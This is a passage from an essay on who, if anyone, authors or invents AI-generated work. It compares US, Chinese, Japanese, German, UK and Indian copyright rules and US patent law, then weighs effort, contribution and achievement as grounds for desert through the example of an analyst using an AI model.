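Users can also control expression by editing the output. Some systems let them mark one region of a picture and regenerate only that part. The Copyright Office said that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let a user control the selection and placement of individual elements, and that it would judge each case on its facts.

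In early 2025 the Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image by Kent Keirsey, the head of Invoke, which makes AI image software. Keirsey started with a generated picture and had the software replace one region after another, about 35 times. The Office first refused registration but changed its mind after seeing a time-lapse recording of the process. The registration covers the selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI material. Keirsey drew none of the picture by hand, but he chose which fragments to use and where to put them, much as a collage maker does.

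By January 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material, and a year later, by its own count, it had registered thousands made using AI. Those registrations protect only the human part of each work, so their owners may be able to enforce much less than the certificates seem to cover.

### Whether AI output needs a new right

Some commenters wanted Congress to protect AI output, either through copyright or through a separate right with a shorter term. The Office recommended neither. It thought AI developers already had enough incentive from patents, copyright in their software, trade secrets and the advantage of being first. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told the Office that the prospect of copyright in outputs drives little or no innovation in the field.

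The Office also feared that protected AI material would crowd out people who make their living from creative work. Universal Music Group had told it that an estimated 170 million AI-generated tracks threatened to dilute musicians' royalties. This argument is weaker than the one about incentives, because those tracks appeared without any new protection and refusing protection won't stop more from appearing. A new right might increase their number, but the Office had no direct evidence of how much.

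Microsoft and GitHub complained that uncertainty would make AI-assisted works less valuable commercially. The Copyright Office answered that courts would clarify the rules, and that a statute couldn't draw bright lines because the result depends on how someone made each work. It said it might reach a different conclusion if users gain more control over what AI systems produce, though it thought automatic rewriting of prompts could reduce that control.

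### Allen v. Perlmutter

The case over *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* tests the Copyright Office's view of prompts. The picture, which shows robed figures in a vast hall, won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Jason Allen made it with Midjourney. He told the Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times, receiving four small pictures each time. He chose one, asked for variations on it and picked one of those, which he then enlarged. He also removed flaws with Photoshop.

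The Office accepted that Allen had added some creative work in editing the picture. It offered to consider registering it if he disclaimed the part Midjourney had made. He declined, and the Office refused registration. Allen sued in 2024. Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* dates his motion for summary judgment, a request to decide the case without a trial, to 25 August 2025. The government filed its own motion in January 2026. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a page tracking the case, listed no ruling by June 2026, and the case still appears undecided.

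Allen argues that copyright requires very little originality and that a prize-winning picture obviously has more of it than a directory. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), government lawyers reply that nobody doubts the picture is original enough, and that the dispute is over who originated it.

Allen mainly argues that he controlled the picture's expression. His prompts described the scene, tone, composition, use of colour and artistic era, and he kept refining them until the picture matched what he had in mind. The government answers that these are categories of ideas, which a system could express in countless ways. It cites guidance in which Midjourney told users to write short, simple prompts and warned that the system would randomise anything they left out. In one example, a request for a green owl-shaped pitcher produced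 twelve pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. Allen refused to disclose his prompts, comparing this to a magician keeping a trick secret. This weakened his position because nobody can check how closely the picture follows his instructions without seeing them.

Allen's best analogy is the camera. In *Sarony* a machine formed the image, and authors do not have to make their works with their own hands. The government accepts both points, but says that Sarony could claim his picture because he had arranged what was in front of the lens, and that Allen described nothing equivalent. Allen could reply that photographers often photograph things they did not arrange, but they still choose where to stand, what to include and when to press the shutter, and those choices fix much of the image before it exists. Allen saw what Midjourney had made of his instructions only after it produced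 the image.

The parties also disagree about luck. Allen cites the history of accidental success in photography and the 1951 remark about a copyist startled by thunder, which suggested that an author may adopt a variation they did not intend. The government calls that remark an aside and reads it as covering accidents in an author's own work, not expression from another source. It adds that randomness does not in itself bar copyright, but that it accounts for too much of Allen's picture. Allen conceded that someone who picks up one shell on a beach may not own it.

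A rough calculation shows why it matters whether Allen's prompts built on one another. At four pictures a time, 624 prompts gave him about 2,500 candidates. Choosing one of them takes at most twelve yes-or-no decisions, far fewer than the picture has details. If he had started each round from the picture he chose in the previous one, he would have made 624 four-way choices, equivalent to 1,248 yes-or-no decisions. Keirsey's 35 edits built on one another in this way. The government says nothing in the record shows that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the last.

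Courts don't measure authorship in this way, and the calculation leaves out a point in Allen's favor. He learned from each result and reworded the next prompt, so the final wording carried information from the earlier rounds even if Midjourney kept no memory of them. The Office's comparison with dice misses this, because practice doesn't improve dice rolls. But a better prompt still has to determine the picture's expression, and he can't show that his did while the prompts are secret.

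The government has the stronger case on this record, but it goes too far when it suggests that Allen could not be the author because any written description of a complex image leaves out important elements. Photographers also do not control many of the details in their images, and courts protect the choices they do make. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013), which both sides cite, the photographer's copyright did not cover his subjects' pose, their clothes or the church behind them. By the same logic, a user whose prompts did determine some particular expression should own the copyright in that part of the output.

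The court may never decide this. It could uphold the refusal on the narrower ground that Allen would not disclaim material he did not make. The government says that if Allen wins, the judge can only send the application back to the Office for reconsideration.

### Objections to the control test

The Office limited its conclusion about prompts to the tools of January 2025, and tools have since changed. Government lawyers said that *Allen* does not concern newer models that let users edit a picture step by step in plain English. With these models a user can keep the figures, move a lamp and change a dress from red to blue. The comparison with re-rolling dice doesn't fit these edits, because each instruction changes an existing picture. A user who gives enough such instructions has a claim much like Keirsey's.

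Better tools may also make users less likely to exercise control. If a model guesses correctly what Ana wants, she has less reason to specify anything, and authorship depends on what she actually determined. Two people using the same system could therefore get different answers about ownership. Several law professors told the Office that a person whose detailed instructions shape the output to their own original conception should count as its author. The Office agreed in principle that users' control could become sufficient, so they disagreed mainly about what the systems could do.

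Artists object that the test describes their work badly. A commentary in the National Law Review points out that many of them work by repeated attempts and keep small accidents in the finished piece, as Pollock did. The Office's answer about Pollock is reasonable, but it is easier to apply to a painter than to an artist who sets up a process and lets it run. The better response is that courts can allow for chance and protect the features of the work that the artist's decisions explain.

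The test is also easy to evade. Allen's application did not mention AI, and the Office learned that he had used it because his prize had made national news. The Office examines about half a million applications a year and depends heavily on what applicants tell it. Someone who registers a generated picture without disclosing the AI use may receive an unrestricted certificate, which courts presume to be valid, while an applicant who discloses it gets a limited one. A knowingly false statement can bring a fine of up to $2,500 and may invalidate the registration, and a defendant in an infringement case can demand the maker's files, but these risks fall mostly on people who sue or become famous.

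Nobody can yet reliably tell from a finished work how someone made it. This is a problem of evidence and does not show that control is the wrong standard, since a test based on effort would be no easier to enforce. At least while the problem lasts, the rule will deny copyright to fewer people than it would if fully enforced.

### Code written by AI

The same test applies to software, which copyright law treats as a kind of writing. In *S.O.S. v. Payday*, describing what a program should do did not make the client its author, which weakens the case for treating engineers who direct AI as authors. If Claude writes over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, as the company told investors, much of that code may have no copyright except where engineers determined or reworked the text, even if their direction was essential to the program.

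Lawyers commonly advise firms to keep records of what their engineers decided. Useful records include design documents, prompts, successive versions of the code and notes on which changes a person made by hand. If a competitor copies the program, the firm can use these records to show which parts it can claim, including an original selection and arrangement of components. Some firms may also have engineers write the most valuable parts themselves. There is little public evidence of how carefully companies do any of this, and keeping detailed records takes up some of the time that AI saves.

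Firms also rely on secrecy. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can sue someone who wrongfully takes valuable information that the company took reasonable steps to keep secret, whether or not a human wrote it. This suits code that runs on a company's own servers better than programs that customers install, because the law allows competitors to study a product they obtained honestly and work out how it functions. Secrecy also gives no protection against a rival who writes similar code independently.

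Contracts can partly make up for the lack of copyright. Suppliers of AI models commonly transfer to their customers whatever rights they have in the output, though OpenAI's terms add "if any". A software firm can also make its own customers promise not to copy its code, but the promise binds only those customers. Open-source projects have the most to lose, because they publish their code and so have no secret to protect. Many use licences that require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source, but if nobody owns copyright in a passage, a stranger can copy it and ignore the licence.

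## Other rules for naming an author or inventor

Under the American test, the sentences Ana accepted from the model probably have no author. Other rules would often give them one, because those rules depend instead on how much thought she put into her instructions, whether she arranged for the report to be produced, or whom she works for.

### Thought put into prompts

The leading Chinese ruling is the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023). In February 2023 Li used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make a picture of a young woman at dusk, and posted it on the social network Xiaohongshu. Liu used it to illustrate a poem about peach blossoms. Li sued for an apology and 5,000 yuan, about $700.

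Li could show the court every step in making the picture. Li had downloaded two models that other people had shared, and typed a list of terms such as "golden hour" and "film grain". A second list, of things to keep out of the picture, came almost entirely from an online forum. After the first result, Li changed the weight of one model, then the seed (the number that fixes the software's random starting point), and finally added some descriptive words to produce the fourth picture, which Liu used.

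The judges accepted that the software had drawn the lines and colours. They still named Li as the author, because Li had designed how the woman would appear, chosen and ordered the prompts, set the parameters and picked the result. They called this "intellectual input". They found the picture original because other users would have entered different prompts and settings and got a different picture. Liu had to apologise and pay 500 yuan. The judges added that Li should label such pictures clearly as AI-made.

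The judges also considered the comparison with hiring a painter, which the US Copyright Office uses against claims by people who write prompts. They reasoned that the painter is normally the author because painters have a will and put their own judgment into the picture. A model has no will and is not a legal person, so they saw no rival to Li's claim. This is the weakest step in the ruling, because having no rival does not make Li the author. Li still did what a client does, and a picture can have no author.

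The judges needed some evidence that Li's choices determined the picture, and the record is mixed. Li lowered the seed by one and got a different picture, which nobody could have predicted from the number. That is very close to what the Office compared to re-rolling dice. But in the last step Li kept the seed and changed the words, altering a picture already on the screen, much as Keirsey did with his picture of a slice of cheese.

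Later Chinese courts have mostly accepted the principle but asked for better proof. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, reports that the Changshu People's Court applied similar reasoning in a case announced in March 2025, protecting an image of half a heart made with Midjourney and Photoshop. In the same month, a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect three pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs, and an appeal failed. *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that, to get protection, the user had to document the process clearly and show distinctive choices that changed what the AI first produced.

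China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* describes a similar refusal by the court that had decided *Li v. Liu*. Zhou had made a picture of a crystal cat pendant while working with a company, which then used it in promotions. Zhou had kept no records from the original session and tried to recreate the picture during the lawsuit. The court treated the recreation as a description of the finished picture, not as evidence of how Zhou had made it.

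In November 2025 a Shanghai court considered a case in which a user sued people for copying the user's prompts. China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People’s Court* (2026) reports that the judges found that the prompts were only unordered lists of common artistic terms, which were ideas and not expression. Li's prompts were also a list of common terms. The two rulings are compatible, since a list may be too plain to protect and still lead to a protectable picture. But if Li's list contained only ideas, the expression in Li's picture must have come from something else, and the seed and the model are the obvious sources.

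China's highest court issued its first guidelines on AI disputes on 7 September 2026 but left open whether AI-generated content can have copyright, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026). IAPP's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* adds that the court acknowledged significant disagreement during drafting and wanted more judicial experience before deciding.

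### Whether effort returns as evidence

Wang Yanjie, a judge who commented on the pendant case, said that generating an image takes much less intellectual effort than painting one, so judges must examine each case more closely for original thought. Prompts, sketches, successive versions and notes on selection should show them what kind of "creative labor" the user put in. Wang advised creators to keep such records as they work.

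This resembles the old sweat of the brow doctrine, but under that doctrine the labour itself earned the copyright. For Wang, a record of labour only helps to show that the user made choices, and a week of random retries would in principle not show any.

In practice, judges will find it hard to separate a user's decisions from the time they spent. Unless judges look for decisions in the records and ignore their length, someone who fumbles for days will do better than a skilled user who gets the right picture from one carefully worded prompt, because the skilled user will have fewer records to show. Records are also easy to fake with AI, which is why cover letters on Freelancer.com stopped being informative. Someone who made a picture in ten seconds could ask a model for rough sketches and a plausible history of revisions. Logs held by the software provider would be harder to forge.

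Chinese courts may also count it against claimants if they cannot reproduce their output from the same prompts, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). Li could do this because Stable Diffusion ran on Li's own computer with a known seed. A customer of an online service may be unable to do so simply because the company has updated its model, which has no bearing on how creative the customer was.

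Japanese police came closer to counting effort directly when they took action against a man who had reproduced images that someone else had made with Stable Diffusion. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) reports that the images' maker said he had given detailed instructions and entered more than 20,000 prompts, and that the police therefore concluded he owned the copyright. No Japanese court has yet found AI output copyrightable, so it is unclear whether a judge would agree.

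Japan's official guidance puts less weight on the number of prompts than the police seem to have done. Ueno, in *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan*, traces the guidance to a 2023 government programme that called for clearer views on what users must contribute creatively. The Agency for Cultural Affairs answered in 2024 that the number of attempts does not matter in itself, but that a user who keeps revising detailed instructions after seeing each result may qualify as an author. The 20,000 prompts would therefore help only if the later ones responded to earlier pictures. The American Office does not count such revision, so a user with the same records could hold copyright in an image in Japan but not in the United States.

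### Free creative choices in the European Union

European courts look for the author's free and creative choices. The EU's Court of Justice set out this standard in *Infopaq* and later applied it to football fixtures. In February 2026 the Munich District Court (2026), a court of first instance, applied it to three logos that a man had made with generative AI. He wanted the court to stop someone else from using them. The logos showed a handshake and a ringing bell, an envelope in front of a building with columns, and a laptop with a book.

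He lost, though the court did not rule out copyright in AI output. According to the headnotes of the official text, AG München's *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026), a person can exert enough creative influence for copyright by changing the output afterwards, or step by step while prompting, provided that the result reflects their personality. The law firm Hogan Lovells summarises the test as whether the creative elements in the prompts dominate the output so much that the whole work counts as the user's creation. Someone who gives general instructions leaves the creative decisions to the AI, as happened with the logos.

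The Munich judge was more open to prompts than the US Copyright Office, but requiring a person's choices to "dominate" sets a high bar. In the United States, Kashtanova could register the visible outline of a drawing inside an otherwise generated picture. Under the Munich test, a person whose choices shape a third of an image might have no claim to the whole image, though they should keep their claim to the parts they drew by hand. The decision binds no other court, and the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on who, if anyone, is the author of AI output.

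### Arranging for a work to exist

British law has had a rule for computer-generated works since 1988. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act covers works that have no human author, and treats the person who undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. Copyright in these works lasts 50 years from the year they were made, instead of the usual author's life plus 70 years.

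The rule does not make clear who that person is. For Ana's report it could be Ana, who wrote the instructions, her employer, who pays for the AI system and assigned the work, or the company that trained the model. In a 2006 case about an arcade pool game, *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games*, the judge David Kitchin held that the images on the screen had been arranged by the man who designed the game and wrote its software, not by the player, who added no artistic skill or labour. Ana has a better claim than the player did, because people who write prompts decide much more than people who aim a cue. AI developers could also use the case to argue that they made the arrangements, but their contracts with customers usually make that irrelevant.

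The larger difficulty is originality. Since *THJ v. Sheridan*, British courts have required a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, but a computer-generated work by definition has no human author. On a strict reading, section 9(3) therefore names an owner for works that cannot qualify for copyright. Courts could avoid this result by holding that Parliament meant a looser standard for these works, requiring only that they not be copied. No British court has decided the question.

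The UK government is keeping section 9(3) under review but would prefer to remove it, according to the IPKat's *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, which expects that AI-assisted works could still have copyright. The government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 March 2026, followed a consultation that ended in February 2025. Ministers found minimal evidence that anyone actively uses the protection, according to SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright*. Repeal would put British users roughly where German ones are, with protection only for their own creative choices.

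The UK provision is not unique, although Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* says it is. Ireland and New Zealand have close copies, and since 1994 India has treated "the person who causes the work to be created" as the author of a computer-generated work. After his American application failed, Stephen Thaler tried to use the Indian version for the same picture. He again named a machine as the author, this time DABUS, an AI system he had built.

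The Registrar, Unnat Pandit, rejected Thaler's application on 31 August 2026. In the Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), he treated originality and authorship as separate matters. He found the picture original because it reproduced no identified earlier work and its composition was neither routine nor inevitable. He did not require a person to have selected each element.

Pandit then found that Thaler was the person who had caused the picture to exist. Thaler had built and configured the system, supplied his own photographs, selected thesaurus entries and sentences, written descriptions linking the words to the pictures, and started the process. He called himself only an "upstream" cause and DABUS the immediate one. Pandit replied that the statute draws no such distinction, and that editors and printers are also closer to a finished book than its author is. Owning or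 designing a machine would not be enough, however, because a person's acts must connect to the particular work.

At a hearing in June 2026, Pandit's office offered Thaler registration if he named himself, but he refused unless the register also recognised DABUS. He had argued that naming him would give a person full credit for a picture he had not directly made and might not have had the skill to make. That argument is fair as far as credit goes, but the register exists so that people who want a licence can find out whom to ask, and DABUS cannot grant one. Pandit left open whether a neutral remark might record the AI's part.

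Separating originality from authorship would remove the contradiction in the British rule, but it allows a work to be creative without anyone having been creative. India's Supreme Court had located originality in the author's skill and judgment, whereas Pandit found it largely in the picture itself, so a court could well disagree with him. Patel (2026), in *India opens copyright door to AI works, rejects AI authors*, notes that the decision also leaves unresolved how much human involvement authorship needs. Thaler trained his system on his own photographs, which hardly any user of a commercial model does.

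### Employers as authors

American law already goes further than calling Ana the author of sentences she did not write. Under the rule on works made for hire, her employer counts as the author of anything she prepares as part of her job, even if the firm contributed no ideas. Copyright then usually lasts 95 years from publication, since a company has no lifetime to measure.

The rule covers much less of what freelancers make. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a charity had commissioned the sculptor James Earl Reid to make a statue of a homeless family. The charity had the idea and visited Reid to check on progress, but the Supreme Court held that directing the work did not make it his employer. Reid was an independent contractor because he used his own tools and studio, set his own hours and took the job for a single fee. For freelance work outside a few listed categories,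 such as contributions to a magazine or a film, even a signed contract cannot make the client the author, although the client can buy the copyright.

American law can call a company an author because the rule moves authorship from the human who created a work to that person's employer. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Millett refused to extend the rule to machines. It therefore doesn't make Ana the author of what her model wrote, and it makes her firm the author of only the sentences she wrote herself, not the ones she accepted from the model. Section 9(3) is more unusual than the American rule because it names an author for a work that never had a human creator.

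Britain and India separate authorship from ownership more clearly than the United States does. The employer normally owns the copyright in an employee's work, but the employee remains the author. In China, a company can count as the author if it directs the work, the work represents the company's will and the company bears responsibility for it. Unlike the American rule, the last condition ties authorship to accountability.

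### Conceiving an invention

A patent must name an inventor. In American law, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention, meaning that they formed a definite and complete idea of it. Labour alone does not make someone an inventor. A 1994 case concerned AZT, the first drug approved for treating HIV. Scientists at the company Burroughs Wellcome had thought of using it against HIV before government researchers tested it on infected human cells. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, held that for five of the six patents the idea was complete before the tests, so the researchers who ran them were not inventors.

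Thaler also tested whether a machine can be an inventor. He named DABUS as the inventor on patent applications for a food container and a flashing emergency light. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that the word "individual" in the Patent Act means a human being. Thaler has applied in 18 jurisdictions, and ThePrint describes South Africa's patent as the only clear grant. That grant is weak support for machine inventorship, because South Africa's patent office checks the form of an application but not whether the invention deserves a patent.

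The UK Supreme Court rejected his applications in December 2023. Kitchin, the judge from the pool game case and by then a Supreme Court justice, wrote that an inventor must be a person. Thaler had also argued that he owned whatever DABUS invented, just as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. The court rejected this because the principle covers new physical things, and an invention is not one. Kitchin remarked that the outcome might have been different if Thaler had called himself the inventor and DABUS a highly sophisticated tool, but Thaler has never wanted to win that way.

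The remark leaves open how much a person must do when AI supplies most of the idea. In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) told examiners to use the test for joint inventors, which requires each person to have contributed significantly to the invention. USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew that advice in November 2025. The law firm Sterne Kessler's *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* explains that the joint-inventor test now applies only among humans, and that a natural person must have formed the definite and complete idea of the invention. In its own summary, the USPTO (2025) stressed that it has no separate standard for AI-assisted inventions.

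Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call this a significant policy shift. The change could help or hurt applicants. Under a strict reading, a chemist who had half of an idea and used an AI to complete it is worse off, because a significant contribution no longer suffices. But if the AI is only a tool, examiners have less reason to ask what it contributed, and the Office normally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors.

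Suppose that while Ana is researching heat pumps, the model proposes a new valve, complete in every detail, and she sees that it would work. On the AZT reasoning, checking the valve would not make her its inventor. If a colleague had proposed it, having a definite and complete idea of it in her own mind would not be enough either, because the colleague thought of it first. With a model there is no such colleague, so she could still make that argument, but her case, like Li's, would depend on the lack of a human rival. That does not show that she conceived the valve, and a court that took conception seriously should probably find that nobody did.

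### Ana's report under each rule

In every country in the table, Ana or her employer can own the paragraphs she wrote herself. The table covers the valve and the passages that the model wrote and she accepted.

| Rule | Deciding fact | Likely result for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| United States, control | Whether her instructions determined the wording | No author for most passages |
| United States, work made for hire | Whether an employee wrote it as part of the job | The firm is the author of Ana's own sentences only |
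| China, intellectual input | Whether her records show distinctive choices | She could be the author with good records; the firm might count as author instead |
| Japan, creative contribution | Whether she gave detailed instructions and revised them in response to results | Possible, but no court has ruled |
| Germany, applying the EU standard | Whether her creative choices dominate the text | Unlikely if she gave ordinary instructions |
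| United Kingdom, section 9(3) | Who made the necessary arrangements | Ana or her firm, if the passages can be original at all |
| India, causation | Who caused this particular work to exist | Probably Ana as author, with her firm as owner |
| Patent law, conception | Who formed the complete idea of the valve | No inventor, if the valve came complete from the model |

Her four hours are not in the middle column, though in China and Japan the records she made during them could matter a great deal. The differences will affect any firm that sells reports abroad, because courts generally use the law of the country where the copying took place to decide whether a work has copyright. A rival could probably reprint the model's paragraphs in Chicago without permission, but could face a plausible lawsuit for doing the same in Delhi.

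## What people deserve: effort, contribution or achievement

A court that names Ana as the author of her report decides what she may do with it, but not whether she deserves as much praise or pay as Ben, who took ten times as long. Philosophers call this a question of desert. Much of the modern discussion starts from *Doing and Deserving* (1970), by the American philosopher Joel Feinberg.

### The form of a desert claim

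The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the usual formula as "S deserves M in virtue of B". S is a person, M is a treatment such as praise, a wage or a punishment, and B is the desert basis, the fact about the person that makes them deserving. Feinberg's examples include a student who deserves a high grade for writing a good paper and a researcher who deserves gratitude for perfecting a serum that prevents a disease.

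Most arguments about what Ana deserves are about whether it should depend on effort, contribution or achievement. Two clients can agree about what happened and still disagree about her fee. One thinks she deserves all of it because the report is good, and the other thinks she doesn't because she worked on it for only four hours.

Feinberg held that B must be a fact about the person, so the age of a distant star can't make anyone deserve anything. Many writers add that the person must be responsible for B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry *Desert* (2002) gives the example of a student who deserves no credit for an excellent paper because she stole it from the internet. The responsibility requirement fails for some kinds of desert, since diners who fall ill from a restaurant's spoiled food deserve compensation for an illness they did not bring about. It is much more plausible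 for praise and reward, and Ana's critics can use it to make their strongest objection by asking how far she is responsible for the quality of a report that a model drafted.

### Desert and entitlement

An entitlement is a claim that someone has under a rule, such as a law or a contract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry, *Desert*, distinguishes entitlement from desert with the case of a wealthy man who leaves everything to a vicious, already rich grandchild and nothing to the poor one who cared for him. The vicious grandchild is entitled to the money but doesn't deserve it. Someone can also deserve something without being entitled to it. An athlete who trains for years deserves a chance to compete, even if the organisers cancel the competition at the last minute and no rule promised her one.

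If a client agreed to pay $100 an hour, Ben is entitled to $4,000 and Ana to $400. If the client agreed to pay $4,000 for a report, each is entitled to $4,000. Neither contract shows what the analysts deserve, but a view about what they deserve could be a reason to prefer one contract to the other.

A client might also pay Ana extra so that she will accept more work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* describes such incentives as forward-looking, whereas a deserved payment is for work already done. The same payment can be both an incentive and deserved, for different reasons.

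### Effort as the basis

In the 1980s Heather Milne and Wojciech Sadurski defended effort as the basis for deserving income. A common argument for that view goes like this:

1. People deserve things only on the basis of what they are responsible for.
2. People deserve wages either for their effort or for what their effort produces.
3. People are responsible for how hard they try, but not for whether they succeed.
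4. So people deserve wages for how hard they try.

If the argument works, Ben deserves more than Ana, and possibly ten times as much.

The third premise is the weakest, because people partly control their results. A surgeon who prepares thoroughly has some responsibility for the patient's recovery, even though luck also plays a role. The second premise also leaves out an option that Julian Lamont and others have defended, compensating people for the burdens of their work. These can include danger, boredom and missed evenings, and they don't always rise with effort. If Ben loves digging through sales figures and Ana hates rewording prompts, his 40 hours may have been less of a burden than they appear.

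The best-known objection to rewarding people for effort is that they can work hard and achieve nothing. A student who spends long hours in the library and writes several drafts but hands in a terrible paper doesn't deserve an A. A terrorist who works hard on a bomb doesn't deserve to succeed either. Defenders of effort usually respond to the terrorist example by requiring that the effort aim at something worthwhile, but this doesn't help with the student, whose aim was fine.

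Defenders of effort could reply that the student deserves something other than an A, such as encouragement or a second attempt. They can also point to people who deserve their pay even though their work produced nothing useful. A chemist who spends a year testing compounds that turn out to be useless has earned her salary, because someone had to find out whether they worked. She seems to differ from the student in that her work was sensibly directed, given what anyone knew when she started. But a defender of effort who accepts this can no longer say that hours count by themselves. Thirty hours spent collecting sales figures by hand count for less if the same figures were available in a free database, and as AI tools improve, more of Ben's work may become unnecessary in the same way.

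Effort is also hard to measure. David Miller (1998), in *Desert and merit*, asks how we can know what people deserve when we cannot see inside their heads. Hours are easy to count, but an hour of concentration is harder for some people than for others, and nobody can say precisely how much of a good performance came from trying and how much from talent or luck. A manager who has worked with both analysts for years can make a fair guess about who tried harder, while a government setting incomes for millions of strangers cannot. But even Ana's manager has little to go on, because Ana drafted in a chat window.

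### Contribution as the basis

David Miller's own theory, in *Social Justice* (1976) and later books, is mainly that people deserve income according to their contribution, meaning the value of what they produce for others. Like the argument from effort, it has roots in Locke's idea that people should have the fruits of their labour, but it gives more weight to what people produce than to the work they put in. Ana's report is as useful to a client as Ben's, so if the value of each report is its maker's contribution, Ana and Ben deserve the same.

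The doubtful step is crediting Ana with the whole value of her report. The philosopher Michael Boylan imagined one man who is given a jigsaw puzzle 80% complete and finishes it, and another who starts from nothing and completes 80%. Many people would give the credit to the man who finished. Boylan asks why, since that man did a quarter as much as the other and had no part in the first 80% of his puzzle.

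Ana's critics will compare her to the man who finished the puzzle. The comparison is only partly fair. The model drafted the report on heat pumps because she told it what to investigate and how; nobody handed it to her half-written. But she can't claim everything it added just because she started the model. Dividing the value between her and the model is a measurement problem, and can be difficult.

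Luck is a deeper problem for this view. Contribution depends on talent, on tools and on what other people happen to want. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) pointed out that the value of someone's work to a firm varies with how many others offer the same skill. He thought it obvious that singers do not become less morally deserving when their voices go out of fashion.

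AI will have a similar effect on analysts. Suppose that once every firm has a good model, the price of a market report falls from $4,000 to $400. Ben writes the same reports as before, and they help his clients just as much, but judged by price, his contribution has fallen by 90%. A contribution theorist can say that price is a poor measure and that usefulness matters instead. But if his clients could have had equally good reports for $400 without him, his work makes less difference than it used to.

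Miller partly answers the worry about luck by separating luck in the performance itself from luck in a person's circumstances. A poor archer who hits the centre of the target three times by fluke does not deserve the prize, because the shots did not come from skill. A good archer still deserves it, even if he was lucky to grow up near an archery club. In Miller's view, background luck affects everyone and should change our judgments only when it clearly and directly affects how people compare with one another. If Ana typed one careless line and happened to get an excellent report, she is like the poor archer. If she directed the model well, her access to it is part of her circumstances, like the good archer's nearby club.

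### Why the idea of desert does not choose between them

Lamont argued that the concept of desert does not determine which basis is correct. People choose a basis using values they already hold for other reasons. Someone who saves a drowning child deserves a reward because people value courage and human life. A student deserves a high grade for excellent work because schools value academic achievement. Most modern theories of deserved pay count only work that raises living standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this to the value societies place on higher living standards, not to the meaning of "deserve".

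This explains why Ana and Ben can each win, depending on who is judging. If they were students and the report was an exercise in market analysis, the teacher would care about what each learned, and Ben probably learned more. A client who needs a forecast by Friday cares about the forecast. Both judges can be right, because they are giving out different things for different purposes.

Lamont does not explain how to decide which value matters in a disputed case. Employers often value skill, loyalty and output at once, and knowing that a value must come from outside the idea of desert does not show how to weigh them. Rawls offered a different explanation for why rewarding contribution and rewarding effort both seem fair. Firms pay more for productive workers because they want what those workers make. They also have to pay more for exhausting or dangerous jobs, because few people would otherwise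 take them. Wages therefore reflect both contribution and effort, and people come to treat each as a principle of justice. Rawls thought that neither could be a basic principle, and that the fairness of wages depends on whether the whole economic system is fair.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon reached a similar conclusion about income in general. He argued that claims to deserve more money are either mistaken or rest on some other idea of justice. He did not deny that people can deserve praise, so on his view Ana could deserve admiration even if she does not deserve a particular fee.

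### Whether anyone deserves their own effort

Rawls argued that rewarding effort doesn't avoid the problem of luck, because even the willingness to make an effort is "dependent upon happy family and social circumstances". A child whose parents praise her for persisting is likely to keep persisting as an adult. Talent matters too, because people try harder at things they are good at. Nobody deserves their parents or their talents. Since we can't work out how much of someone's effort came from this good fortune, Rawls concluded that rewarding people for what they deserve is impracticable.

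Other philosophers have drawn a stronger argument from Rawls's remarks, though he may not have meant to endorse it. On this argument, nobody deserves anything, because everything we do results from causes we did not deserve. The argument works only if people must deserve whatever makes them deserving. Then the cellist Mstislav Rostropovich would deserve praise for his playing only if he deserved the musical gift he was born with.

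In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick rejected the premise that whatever makes a person deserving must itself be deserved "all the way down". If it had to be, people would need to deserve their gifts, and also whatever made them deserve those gifts, and so on without end, which is impossible. This requirement would rule out blame as well as praise, since a murderer could not deserve punishment unless he had first deserved his character. Alan Zaitchik added that we are more confident that some people deserve some things than we are of any premise implying that nobody deserves anything.

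This reply is convincing against the claim that undeserved advantages remove desert altogether. Ana did not need to deserve her quick mind or her employer's AI subscription to deserve praise for directing the model skilfully. But the reply does not answer Rawls's practical worry that a person's effort is too poor a guide to what they deserve when we can't separate it from their luck.

Some philosophers have also tried to answer the practical worry. George Sher argued that unequal effort does not prove unequal ability to make an effort, and that people who find effort harder can often compensate by taking more care. Steven Wu argues in a thesis that what counts is making an effort, not having the ability to make one. This seems right for two people with roughly equal chances, but it is less reassuring when one had to fight for time to study and the other had a private tutor, because the same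 visible effort may have been much harder for one than for the other.

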